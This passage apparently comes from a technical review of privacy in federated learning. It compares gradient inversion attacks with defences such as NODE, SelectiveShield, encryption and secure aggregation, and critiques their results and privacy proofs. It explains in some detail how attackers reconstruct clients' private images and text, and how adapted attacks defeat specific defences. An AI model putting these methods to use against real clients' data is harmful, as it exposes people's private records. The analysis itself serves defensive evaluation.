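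Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, measured how much accuracy drops when CENSOR stays on throughout training. It fell by 14% on CIFAR-10, 8% on handwritten letters, 18% on recognising activities from motion sensors and 9% on spoken commands. They also ran attacks on handwritten digits in the later epochs, when CENSOR was off, and PSNR rose from 8.2 to 16.4 decibels. In these tests, CENSOR either protected the client throughout training or preserved accuracy, but not both.

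Zhang and colleagues did test CENSOR against an attacker who knew about the defence. The attacker averaged many perpendicular versions of the dummy gradient, which left PSNR almost unchanged at 13.4. But random perpendicular vectors largely cancel when averaged, so the attacker had little left to match. The lengths are a better clue, because CENSOR gives every layer exactly the length of its true gradient. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker with a list of suspected records could compute each record's gradient and see which one matches. If a client has trained on one of those records, the lengths will still match in every layer under CENSOR.

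### NODE's comparison on small photographs

Ren and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 with three simulated clients. Each client took one step per round on a batch of 16 images, with an initial learning rate of 0.1. They used sigmoid activations, which map every value to between 0 and 1, because earlier work had found networks with these activations easier to attack.

One of the five attacks was by Zhu and colleagues and another by Geiping and colleagues. The other three were iDLG, which first works out the label; CI-Net, which adjusts the weights of an image generator until its images produce a matching gradient; and DGGI, which uses a diffusion model. The defences included dual gradient pruning (DGP), which removes both the largest and the smallest entries, and gradient dropout, a method from 2026. The team labels its uniform noise DP-SGD.

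These are the CIFAR-10 results, with SSIM scores for each attack. Lower SSIM means better protection.

| Defence | Accuracy | Zhu | Cosine | iDLG | CI-Net | DGGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.21% | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Pruning 90% | 89.66% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Uniform noise, 0.001 | 87.09% | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Uniform noise, 0.004 | 85.06% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
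| Soteria | 89.20% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Outpost | 61.68% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| DGP | 89.50% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Gradient dropout | 87.84% | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| NODE, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 90.30% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| NODE, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 89.31% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

NODE at 0.2 was more accurate than every other defence here and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with no defence. It also protected against all five attacks better than the stronger uniform noise did, and was about five percentage points more accurate.

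Moderate noise was not enough against CI-Net. At $\alpha = 0.7$, where the noise is about as long as the gradient, the model lost no accuracy, but CI-Net still scored 0.96. Its score fell to 0.56 at $\alpha = 0.3$.

NODE's advantage over DGP comes almost entirely from the CI-Net attack. Averaged over the other four attacks, DGP scores 0.054 and NODE at 0.2 scores 0.059. Guo and colleagues found that CI-Net worked on networks with sigmoid activations but failed with every other activation they tried. They measured the values entering the activation function and found most of them between −2 and 2, where the sigmoid is nearly a straight line and so is easier to invert. Using sigmoid activations makes the test harder for every defence, but it also exaggerates how much the difference between NODE and DGP would matter in most networks, because few current networks use them.

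Tuning may matter as well, since Ren and Zhang don't describe any search for the best settings of each rival method. They tried uniform noise at two fixed strengths. The weaker noise reduced accuracy by 4.1 points, and the stronger, with 16 times the variance, reduced it by only two more. In theory, noise alone would produce a much larger difference, so something else, perhaps clipping or the learning rate, may account for part of the loss.

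Outpost's accuracy of 61.68% is far below other published results. Its designers reported an accuracy loss of 2.19% on CIFAR-10, and Luo and colleagues found it about as accurate as an undefended model. The number of local steps could explain some of the difference. Outpost always alters the first step of a local run but leaves most steps of a long run unaltered. If it restarts its step count every round, clients that take one step per round alter every gradient they send.

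A second measure of similarity, the feature similarity index (FSIM), casts doubt on some of the privacy scores. It compares images by features such as edges, and lower again means better protection. On CIFAR-10 under CI-Net, Soteria protected far better than Outpost by SSIM, but its FSIM was 0.99, slightly worse than no defence, while Outpost's was 0.64. By FSIM, DGP (0.63) also did slightly better than NODE at 0.2 (0.65), although NODE at 0.1 did best (0.57). Soteria's FSIM results for X-rays and ImageNet are identical to four decimal places, including their standard deviations, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

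### X-rays, larger photographs and running time

Ren and Zhang repeated the comparison on chest X-rays and ImageNet. They gave no accuracy figures for ImageNet, so those results don't show the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

| Defence | X-ray accuracy | X-rays, CI-Net | X-rays, DGGI | ImageNet, CI-Net | ImageNet, mean of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.19% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
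| Pruning | 86.11% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Uniform noise, 0.001 | 85.15% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Uniform noise, 0.004 | 84.99% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Soteria | 89.01% | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Outpost | 87.90% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DGP | 89.18% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Gradient dropout | 86.24% | 0.08 | 0.14 | – | – |
| NODE, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 89.79% | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
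| NODE, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 89.26% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On the X-rays, NODE at 0.1 gave the best protection against CI-Net and matched the accuracy of DGP. At 0.2 it was the most accurate defence, but only by 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. Uniform noise at 0.004 and gradient dropout both protected better against CI-Net than NODE at 0.2, but lost several points of accuracy. Outpost reached 87.90% here, so it isn't as inaccurate on every dataset as it was on CIFAR-10.

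On ImageNet, the three older attacks recovered little even without a defence. Against DGGI, DGP scored 0.01, which was better than NODE's 0.06 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.03 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

NODE adds little to the running time, since the client only draws one random vector and calculates a few sums. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 103 seconds with NODE and 84 without a defence. Uniform noise took 108 seconds at one strength and 115 at the other. The strength should not affect the running time, so differences of a few seconds mean little. Soteria took 9,349 seconds, about 111 times as long as training without a defence.

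### Why NODE is not equivalent to DP-SGD

Under Ren and Zhang's privacy theorem, NODE has the same privacy budget as DP-SGD with noise level $\sigma = \tan\theta/b$. Here $b$ comes from the assumption that no single example's gradient is more than $b$ times as long as the average gradient over the dataset.

The noise in NODE changes the direction of the gradient at random, but the length of the result is not random at all:

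$$\lVert \tilde g\rVert = \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\alpha}$$

An observer who knows $\alpha$ can get the exact length of the true gradient by multiplying the sent gradient's length by $\alpha$. In the earlier example, the sent gradient has length 2.5 and the true one 0.5. If one extra record changed the true length to 0.51, the sent length would change to 2.55, and the observer could tell with certainty whether the client's data include that record. This violates DP, so NODE has no DP guarantee at any setting of $\alpha$.

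The leak can be much worse in a simple model. In the hundred-neuron example, the gradient is the list of output errors, which the attacker knows, multiplied by the pixel's value. The attacker can divide the length of the gradient by the length of that list to get the pixel's exact value, however strong the noise is. In a real batch, one length cannot determine the values of thousands of pixels.

The proof does not account for the leak because it treats the clipping length and the noise as public constants. NODE sets the clipping length to $b\lVert\nabla L\rVert$ and the noise to $\tan\theta\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert$, where $\nabla L$ is the average gradient, so both depend on the private data. DP-SGD fixes both before using the data, so neither can reveal anything about a record.

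The assumption about $b$ also breaks down near the end of training. Suppose two images have gradients of 1 and −0.99 on a single parameter. Their average is 0.005, so $b$ must be at least 200, and even the theorem's formula gives a noise level of only 0.024 at $\alpha = 0.2$. At a minimum of the loss, where the average is zero, no finite $b$ satisfies the assumption unless every image's gradient is zero.

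The proof also contains a scaling error. In DP-SGD, $\sigma$ sets the noise on each coordinate, but the proof uses it for the length of the whole noise vector. Correcting this divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 3,300 for a ResNet-18. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the noise level is then at most 0.0015, even if $b$ is 1.

That would be a very weak guarantee even if the client fixed the noise and the clipping length in advance. One image in a batch of 16 could shift the average gradient by a sixteenth of the clipping length, which makes $\mu$, the measure from the previous section, about 43 for a single step. At that value an attacker would almost never be wrong. The stronger uniform noise in the comparison gives a $\mu$ of about 16, which is not much better.

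The evidence for NODE's protection therefore comes from the attack tests, and none of the five attacks was designed for NODE. The cosine attack aims for a cosine close to 1, but the true images have a cosine of only $\alpha$. An attacker who knew about NODE could search for a gradient with that cosine and the right length. An attacker with a list of suspected batches could check the cosine and length for each one, and a wrong batch would almost never match both.

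Most of the noise also lies in directions that an attacker can ignore. A batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images has 49,152 pixel values, so small changes to the images can move the gradient in at most 49,152 independent directions out of 11.2 million. Only about 6.6% of the noise's length falls in those directions. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the full noise is five times as long as the gradient, but the part that affects an attacker whose guess is already close to the true images is only about a third as long as the gradient. This calculation doesn't show whether an attack could get that close.

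## SelectiveShield: encrypting the sensitive components and adding noise to the rest

Cryptography avoids most of the accuracy loss that noise causes, but it takes extra computing time and sometimes far more network traffic. *SelectiveShield* (Li, Yan and Liu, 2025) combines the two. Clients encrypt the parameters that many of them consider sensitive, keep some others on the device and add noise to the rest.

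### What each kind of cryptography hides

With homomorphic encryption, clients encrypt their updates with a public key. The server can't read the updates or their sum because it doesn't have the secret key. Most recent systems use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon, 2026) describes such a system. Its server can still determine which clients took part, how large the model is and how many examples each client has. After the first round, it can no longer read the model's weights, which a gradient inversion attack needs.

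The clients usually hold the same secret key. *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that a server that obtains this key from one client can decrypt everyone's updates. Threshold encryption prevents this by splitting the key, so that several clients must cooperate to decrypt anything.

Secure aggregation usually relies on random masks that cancel out. Each pair of clients agrees on a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 3, 5 and 2, and the masks are 40 for the first and second clients, 17 for the first and third, and 8 for the second and third. They send $3+40+17=60$, $5-40+8=-27$ and $2-17-8=-23$, which add up to the true total of 10. Real protocols draw the masks from a huge range and use modular arithmetic, so a single masked value reveals nothing. If the third client loses its connection, the other two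 messages add up to 33 instead of 8, so the protocol needs a way to remove the leftover masks.

### What the sum still reveals

The server sees the sum of the clients' updates under secure aggregation, and the clients see it under homomorphic encryption. The sum is harder to attack than a single update, but it can expose one client if the others contribute zeros. In the word-count model, the gradient for a word is zero unless the client typed it. If only one client typed "insulin", the sum for that word is that client's value.

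A malicious server can cause this deliberately by altering the model so that other clients' updates are zero at chosen positions. In *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) propose revealing a total only where enough clients contributed a non-zero value. To count the contributors, the server has to learn which positions are non-zero in each client's update. Suimon and colleagues consider this a minor risk, but in the word-count model those positions would reveal every word a client typed.

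Clients can also use the sum to recover another client's update. If only two take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. In a larger group, all the clients but one would have to collude to get the remaining client's.

Jin and colleagues describe homomorphic encryption as achieving differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$. This applies only to an observer who can't decrypt. The clients decrypt an exact sum, so they can still attempt membership inference.

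Limiting that risk requires noise, and secure aggregation reduces the amount needed. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes distributed differential privacy, in which each client adds a share of the noise. If the guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the sum of the updates, each of 100 clients can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without secure aggregation, each client would need a standard deviation of 1 to protect its own update, and the noise on the sum would have a standard deviation of 10.

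### Measured costs

According to *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, homomorphic encryption can increase communication by 10 to 100 times and computation by similar factors. It cites Jin and colleagues, whose own measurements for communication are mostly near the lower end. They used three clients, an Intel i7-7700 processor and an Nvidia T4 graphics card:

| Model | Parameters | Size unencrypted | Size encrypted | Increase in size | Increase in processing time |
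|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 101 | 1.1 KB | 266 KB | 241 times | 151 times |
| LeNet | 88,648 | 350 KB | 5.97 MB | 17.5 times | 58 times |
| ResNet-18 | 12.6 million | 48 MB | 797 MB | 16.6 times | 18 times |
| BERT | 109 million | 418 MB | 6.78 GB | 16.6 times | 7 times |
| Llama 2 | 6.74 billion | 13.5 GB | 417 GB | 30.9 times | 5.4 times |

CKKS encrypts numbers in blocks. Each block consists of two polynomials and holds half as many values as one polynomial has coefficients, so each value takes up four large coefficients. In these tests, this took roughly 64 bytes per parameter, compared with four bytes for an ordinary number. The increase is larger for Llama 2 because its unencrypted parameters take only two bytes each. The linear model has to use a whole block, which has room for 4,096 values.

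Newer measurements show how much the overhead of encryption depends on the model. Saengtong and colleagues tested a network with 6.6 million parameters on a desktop computer with an i7-11700K processor and an RTX 4060 graphics card. Encryption and decryption took 7.5 seconds per round, while training took 1.3 seconds. Each client sent and received 257 to 468 MB per round, five to nine times the 53 MB needed for unencrypted parameters. The smallest encrypted blocks were too imprecise to train a usable model, but moderate settings matched the accuracy of unencrypted training.

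For a convolutional network with 30,200 parameters, encryption and decryption took 0.04 seconds and training took 2 seconds. Convolutional networks reuse their weights, so they can need a lot of computation to train but have few parameters to encrypt. *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) also reports that encryption, extra traffic and digital signatures together added only 6.4% to the training time of a small model with 71,700 parameters.

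Special hardware can speed up encryption. In *FedBit* (2025), encryption took 52% of a 21-second CIFAR-10 round on an ordinary processor. With hardware acceleration, the round took 9 seconds and encryption took 4.5% of it. *A Privacy-Centric Approach* (2025) moves the work to the server. Each round, the client spends 0.008 seconds on ordinary encryption and the server spends 39.8 seconds per client. For 1,000 clients, that is about 11 hours if the server handles them one at a time.

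Secure aggregation adds little computation and network traffic in small groups. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), five clients shared a model with 46,860 parameters. Generating the masks took each client about 10 milliseconds per round on a standard processor and added no traffic after an initial exchange of keys.

Large groups of phones are harder to coordinate. For 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, Mehmood and colleagues found that a round took 298 seconds with an earlier protocol, OPA, and 65 seconds with their own, DisAgg. They ran the computation on a Xeon Gold 5220 processor and estimated the network time from typical 5G speeds. In DisAgg, each client splits its update into random-looking shares instead of masking it, and a committee of clients adds the shares up. This puts much of the load on the committee members. With a million clients and a million parameters, each member would have to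 download over 12 GB per round, or about 269 MB with a larger committee and a slower protocol. Accuracy was the same as with unprotected aggregation.

Encryption adds traffic roughly in proportion to the share of the update that is encrypted. For a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, Jin and colleagues found that encrypting the whole update multiplied traffic by 16.6, encrypting 30% multiplied it by 5.7, and encrypting 10% multiplied it by 2.6.

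### How SelectiveShield divides an update

After local training, a SelectiveShield client gives each parameter a Fisher score, the square of its gradient over the client's data. Within each layer, it rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde I_j = \frac{I_j - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}, \qquad I_j = g_j^2$$

It then marks every parameter with a score above a threshold $\tau$ as sensitive. As in Outpost, this selects the largest gradient entries. If the smallest entry is close to zero, a threshold of 0.1 selects entries at least 32% as large as the largest in their layer.

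Clients with different data mark different parameters, but the server can add encrypted values only if all clients encrypt the same positions. The clients therefore compare their choices, and they all encrypt a parameter if at least a fraction $\rho$ of them marked it. Otherwise, the clients that marked it keep their values on the device. Each client clips its remaining values and adds Gaussian noise. For example, with 20 clients and $\rho = 0.5$, they all encrypt a parameter that 12 of them marked. If only four marked it, those four keep their values and the other 16 upload noisy ones. The server can infer from a missing value that the client's gradient there was relatively large.

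To avoid giving clients the secret key, Li and colleagues use two servers. The first adds up the encrypted and noisy values. The second, which the clients must trust, decrypts the encrypted total and sends out the new model. The second server never receives an individual encrypted update unless the two servers collude.

The differential privacy calculation covers only the noisy values. The encrypted parameters have no noise, so every client receives their exact total in the new model. The calculation also omits the information that the choice of parameters reveals, as does the one in AIGU-DPFL.

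### Accuracy, protection and overhead

Li and colleagues trained small networks with 20 clients for ten rounds, with an uneven mix of classes and a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1. They compared SelectiveShield with two noise-based methods and with FedML-HE and MaskCrypt, which encrypt part of the update. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The ranges for SelectiveShield cover different values of $\tau$:

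| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedAvg | 53.8% | 24.5% | 98.2% | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| DP-SGD | 49.2% | 30.8% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 84.6% |
| MaskCrypt | 56.6% | 32.9% | 98.1% | 88.7% | 86.7% |
| FedML-HE | 57.1% | 27.0% | 98.2% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| SelectiveShield | 54.2–58.7% | 39.7–41.6% | 98.1–98.2% | 89.2–89.4% | 87.7–88.0% |

SelectiveShield has a clear lead only on CIFAR-100. This lead may come from keeping individually important parameters on the device, which could help each client's model fit its own data. Weaker noise can't explain the lead over FedML-HE and MaskCrypt, because neither needs noise.

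The results also vary a lot from run to run. FedML-HE and MaskCrypt both leave the values of an update essentially unchanged, so they should be about equally accurate, but they differ by six points on CIFAR-100. The SelectiveShield figures come from the best settings in a search. On CIFAR-10 with $\tau = 0.2$, accuracy was 53.6%, 50.7% and 58.7% for three values of $\rho$, and the comparison uses the 58.7% figure. On CIFAR-100, six of the 48 settings ended at about 1% accuracy, no better than guessing.

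The stated $\varepsilon$ is hard to reconcile with this accuracy. By the published formula, ten rounds at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$ require noise with a standard deviation of about 13 times the clipping length on every noisy parameter. The CIFAR-10 network has about 1.07 million parameters, so even after averaging over 20 clients, the noise would be more than 2,500 times as long as the longest update that clipping allows. A model could hardly learn from such noisy updates, so the experiments probably used much weaker noise or counted the privacy loss in some other way.

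The evidence on protection is limited to an attack that infers labels. Li and colleagues ran this test without noise to isolate the effect of encrypting some parameters and keeping others local. With 4.9% of the parameters encrypted and 1% kept local, the attack identified which classes were present with 40% accuracy. Its accuracy was 90% with 2.3% encrypted and 1% local, and 100% with no parameters encrypted or kept local. They give no scores for reconstructed images, with or without noise.

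Some of the most accurate runs encrypted almost nothing. On the most uneven division of CIFAR-10, the most accurate setting encrypted 0.08% of the parameters and kept 0.84% local. The other 99% relied on noise, and nobody had measured how well that noise protected them.

Encrypting only 0.08% of the network's parameters didn't save much time either. In that run, encryption took 6.4 seconds and training took 29.6 on a machine with an RTX 4090 graphics card and a Xeon Platinum 8369B processor. With decryption and aggregation, the overhead was 28% of the training time. Encrypting even fewer parameters would make little difference, because 0.08% is only about 860 parameters and an encrypted block can hold thousands of values. Encrypting 32% of the parameters added about as much time as training itself.

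### Four rules for choosing what to encrypt

SelectiveShield's Fisher score is one way to choose which parameters to encrypt. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* compares four others: input sensitivity, the size of the gradient entry, the size of the parameter, and the product of gradient and parameter.

The argument for gradient size starts from a bound on the distance between the true image $x$ and a reconstruction $x^*$:

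$$\lVert x^* - x \rVert \ge \frac{1}{C_g}\,\lVert g^* - g \rVert$$

Here $g$ and $g^*$ are the gradients that the two images produce, and $C_g$ limits how fast the gradient can change with the image. The researchers assume that the attacker matches every visible entry but gets arbitrary values for the encrypted ones. Encrypting the largest entries then allows the largest mismatch. But if the visible entries are enough to determine the image, the attacker recovers it exactly, and the recovered image's gradient matches at the encrypted positions too. The bound is then zero, so it can't show that encryption has worked.

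The argument for the product rule also assumes that the gradient hardly changes as all the weights shrink to zero, but in a typical deep network almost all of the gradient disappears when the weights reach zero. The case for either rule therefore rests on the experiments.

The researchers attacked gradients from single examples, assuming an attacker who knew the label and ignored the encrypted entries. They ran the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues on ten CIFAR-100 images. For text, they used LAMP, which searches for a sentence with a matching gradient, and DAGER, which recovers the words analytically from the attention layers of a language model. They repeated each attack at least five times and kept the best reconstruction.

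The target was an LPIPS of at least 0.3 for images and a ROUGE-1 score, which measures the overlap in single words, of at most 0.2 for text. The table shows the smallest encrypted fraction of the gradient that met the target, with a dash where none of the tested fractions did. CoLA and SST-2 are collections of sentences.

| Attack | Model and data | Input sensitivity | Gradient × parameter | Gradient size | Parameter size |
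|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Cosine | CNN, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 30% | 20% | – |
| LAMP | BERT, CoLA | – | 60% | 40% | – |
| LAMP | GPT-2, CoLA | – | 50% | 10% | – |
| LAMP | GPT-2, SST-2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| DAGER | GPT-2, CoLA | 0.5% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| DAGER | GPT-2, SST-2 | 0.2% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

Selecting by gradient size worked best, or tied for best, against the cosine attack and LAMP. Selecting by parameter size failed against both but worked best against DAGER, which needs only a small part of the gradient. The researchers suggest that the largest parameters tend to lie in the attention layers DAGER uses. No rule was best against every attack, and a client can't know which attack it will face.

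Gradient and parameter sizes need no extra computation, and the product took 0.1 seconds or less on average. Calculating input sensitivity exactly took 81 seconds for LeNet and about half an hour for the CNN, on a machine with a T4 graphics card. Even approximating it took an average of 57 minutes for BERT and 44 minutes for GPT-2.

The fractions in the table are specific to these attacks. Jin and colleagues stopped Zhu and colleagues' older attack on a LeNet of the same size by encrypting only 10% of its parameters, chosen by a related sensitivity measure. The input sensitivity rule needed 30% against the cosine attack. Encrypting the largest 20% of LeNet's gradient entries still leaves about 71,000 visible, and a better search might recover the image's 3,072 pixel values from them even though this one failed.

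### Why encryption sets a limit for noise

These experiments also say something about defences that put noise on selected components and leave the rest exact. An attacker who knows which components are noisy can discard them, as Balunović and colleagues did with Soteria's layer. What remains is exactly what the attacker would have seen if the client had encrypted those components. Write $g_S$ for the selected part of the gradient, $g_R$ for the rest and $A$ for an attack:

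$$\min_A \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A(g_R,\, g_S + \text{noise}) - x \rVert^2 \;\le\; \min_A \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A(g_R) - x \rVert^2$$

The best attack on the noisy update is at least as accurate as the best attack on the encrypted one, because the attacker can ignore the noisy components. So if an attack succeeds when the client encrypts a set of components, no amount of noise on that set will stop it.

In the hundred-neuron example, noise comes close to this limit. With noise of 0.49 on the strong neuron and 0.01 on each of the others, the attacker's uncertainty about the pixel was 0.1000. Hiding the strong neuron completely would raise it only to 0.1005.

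The limit rules out some placements of noise. When the researchers encrypted all of GPT-2's attention layers, which make up about 23% of the gradient, LAMP still recovered CoLA sentences with an average ROUGE-1 score of 0.71. Noise on those layers alone therefore couldn't have protected the sentences. On LeNet, encrypting 10% of the gradient didn't reach the target under any of the four rules, so adding noise to the same 10% would have failed too.

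Ordinary tests can make noise look better than encryption, because an attacker can easily recognise encrypted entries and leave them out, while noisy entries can mislead an attack that tries to match every entry. Noise loses this advantage once the attacker works out which entries are noisy.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because noise may be too weak to stop an attack that encrypting the same components would stop. The limit also doesn't constrain a defence that adds noise to every component, as Chen and colleagues' rule generally does, because encrypting every component would leave the attacker nothing to match.

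## Attacks trained to see through noise

Gradient matching searches for an image whose gradient reproduces everything the client sent, including the noise. If the noise is strong, the search distorts the image to fit it and produces static. The search then can't use the information in the gradient, but an attacker who knows how the client added the noise and what private images usually look like may still be able to.

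Suppose an attacker can estimate a pixel's brightness from a noisy gradient with a typical error of 0.30, and brightness across images follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20. An attacker who relies on gradient matching alone does worse than one who always guesses the average, which has a typical error of 0.20. Combining the reading with the bell curve reduces the error to about 0.17. With real images, the attacker can reduce it much further, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and the noise can be averaged over all of them.

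### Learning to Invert: training on defended gradients

An attacker can train a neural network to work out this weighting, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) did in *Learning To Invert*. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that knows the model's weights and the defence, and has a collection of images similar to the private ones. The server calculates the gradient of each of its own images, applies the defence to it, and trains the network to predict the images from these defended gradients. It then uses the network to predict a client's private images from the client's defended gradient.

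Adapting the attack to a new defence only requires new training pairs. If a client uses a published rule to choose where to add noise, the server can apply the same rule to its own images, and the network can learn which components to give less weight to.

Wu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images protected by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. This is the noise level that stopped Zhu and colleagues' attack and cut their model's accuracy to 45%. The table gives the mean squared error over 1,000 images, where higher means better protection:

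| Network | Images per batch | Cosine attack | Attack using an image generator | Learning to Invert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1 | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |
| LeNet | 4 | 0.206 | 0.157 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-20 | 1 | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 0.123 | 0.229 | 0.039 |

CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so always guessing the average colour gives a mean squared error of about 0.06. Both matching attacks did worse than this baseline. Learning to Invert did better than the baseline in every row, and its error for single images on LeNet was one fifth as large. It also worked when the client kept only the largest 1% of gradient entries (error 0.029) or only their signs (0.014).

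The server had 50,000 images from the same dataset, a generous assumption, but 5,000 worked almost as well. With 500, the attack still beat both matching attacks on defended gradients. The error was very high when none of the server's images came from the private classes. Wu and colleagues then added artificial images with realistic frequency patterns, which reduced the error on noisy gradients to 0.029.

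These networks were small, with 15,000 and 270,000 parameters, and the batches held at most four images. The inversion network also learns the gradients of only one set of model weights, so the server would need to train it again to attack a later round. Training took about 1.5 hours, which would not stop a server that stores the updates and attacks them later.

### Gradient Diffusion: removing the noise first

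*Gradient Diffusion* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to remove noise from the gradient before inverting it. Diffusion models, which are behind many image generators, learn to turn noise into data by removing a little noise at a time. A gradient with Gaussian noise resembles an intermediate stage of that process, so the model can start there and complete the remaining steps.

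The attacker trains the diffusion model on clean gradients from a substitute network whose gradients have the same shape as the client's. In the tests, the substitute network used pictures of clothing, while the private images were handwritten digits or photographs. The attacker then uses the model to denoise the client's gradients and runs an ordinary inversion attack on the result.

The noise came from the standard DP formula with $\delta = 0.00001$. These are the PSNR scores in decibels for the strongest version of the attack, which also trained on noisy gradients. GRNN is an older attack that trains a generator to produce both the image and its label.

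| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Zhu and colleagues' attack | Cosine attack | GRNN | Gradient Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 14.7 | 20.9 |
| MNIST | 10 | 17.1 | 6.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 18.6 | 6.0 | 21.2 | 23.5 |

Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 209% over the older attacks, but much of that comes from comparisons with attacks that recovered almost nothing. On CIFAR-100 at $\varepsilon = 1$, their attack beat GRNN by only half a decibel. The gain on handwritten digits was much larger.

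The noise was also weak. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the noisy CIFAR-100 gradients had a cosine of 0.979 with the clean ones, so the noise was only about a fifth as long as the gradient. Denoising raised the cosine to 0.990, removing roughly a third of the noise's length. By comparison, NODE's noise at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 4.9 times as long as the gradient. The noise can be weak because the formula divides by the number of records in the smallest client's dataset, so clients with a lot of data add very little.

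The attack works despite Gaussian or Laplace noise, including noise that varies from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues say it doesn't work against defences like Soteria, which change the representation instead of adding noise.

### CI-Net: searching among plausible images

Zhu and colleagues' attack adjusts each pixel separately, so it can end up producing static. CI-Net matches the gradient by adjusting the weights of a convolutional image generator. Such a generator builds a picture from patterns that span many pixels, so it produces shapes and smooth surfaces more readily than static. Fitting the noise in the gradient would require static, so the generator tends to fit the image first.

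Other attacks keep a pre-trained generator fixed and search only its inputs, which restricts the search much more. For a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images protected by NODE at $\alpha = 0.2$, an attacker searching over all the pixels faces noise about a third as long as the gradient. If a generator described each image with 128 numbers instead of 3,072, the noise affecting the search would be only about 7% as long as the gradient, but the attacker could find only images that the generator can produce. CI-Net is less strictly limited because it changes the generator's weights, which changes the images it can produce.

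In *Safeguarding Federated Learning from Data Reconstruction Attacks via Gradient Dropout*, Sotthiwat, Zhang and colleagues tested CI-Net against uniform noise on a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, the kind of network CI-Net works best on. For batches of eight CIFAR-10 images, noise strong enough to bring SSIM below 0.2 reduced accuracy by at least 12 points. For single images, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 or 0.005 didn't protect the data adequately.

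CI-Net tries to match the noisy gradient without using any knowledge of the defence. Its scores, including those in the NODE comparison, therefore don't show what an attacker who also modelled the noise could recover.

### Older defences against adapted attacks

Luo and colleagues took defences that hid MNIST digits from the cosine attack and made one simple change to the attack for each. These are the PSNR scores in decibels before and after the change:

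| Defence | Standard attack | Adapted attack | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning 90% | 12.9 | 36.1 | Pruned the dummy gradient in the same places |
| Dual gradient pruning | 9.7 | 35.6 | Same |
| Soteria | 10.8 | 38.7 | Same |
| PRECODE | 3.6 | 57.4 | Searched for the hidden random values too |
| Mixed quantisation | 4.3 | 45.7 | Searched for the hidden value ranges too |
| Random learning rates | 12.9 | 31.2 | Searched for the learning rate too |

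PRECODE inserts a random step into the network itself. The test of random learning rates used Zhu and colleagues' attack, because the cosine attack does not depend on a gradient's length and so defeats that defence without being modified.

An attacker can find the pruned places by looking for zeros in the client's gradient. In the NODE comparison, dual gradient pruning scored about as well as NODE against four of the five attacks, but none of those attacks looked for the zeros.

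Luo and colleagues also considered an attacker who adds random noise to the dummy gradient many times and averages the results. They show that this can't help against added noise, because the client drew its noise only once and averaging doesn't remove it. They conclude that noise resists practical adaptive attacks, but their argument rules out only this one. It doesn't apply to an attacker who gives less weight to the noisier components or one who trains an inversion network.

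### SVDefense: deleting patterns from the gradient

Luo and colleagues wanted a defence that alters every component and can't be undone. SVDefense treats each layer's gradient as a table of numbers and uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to write it as a sum of simple patterns, each a column times a row:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

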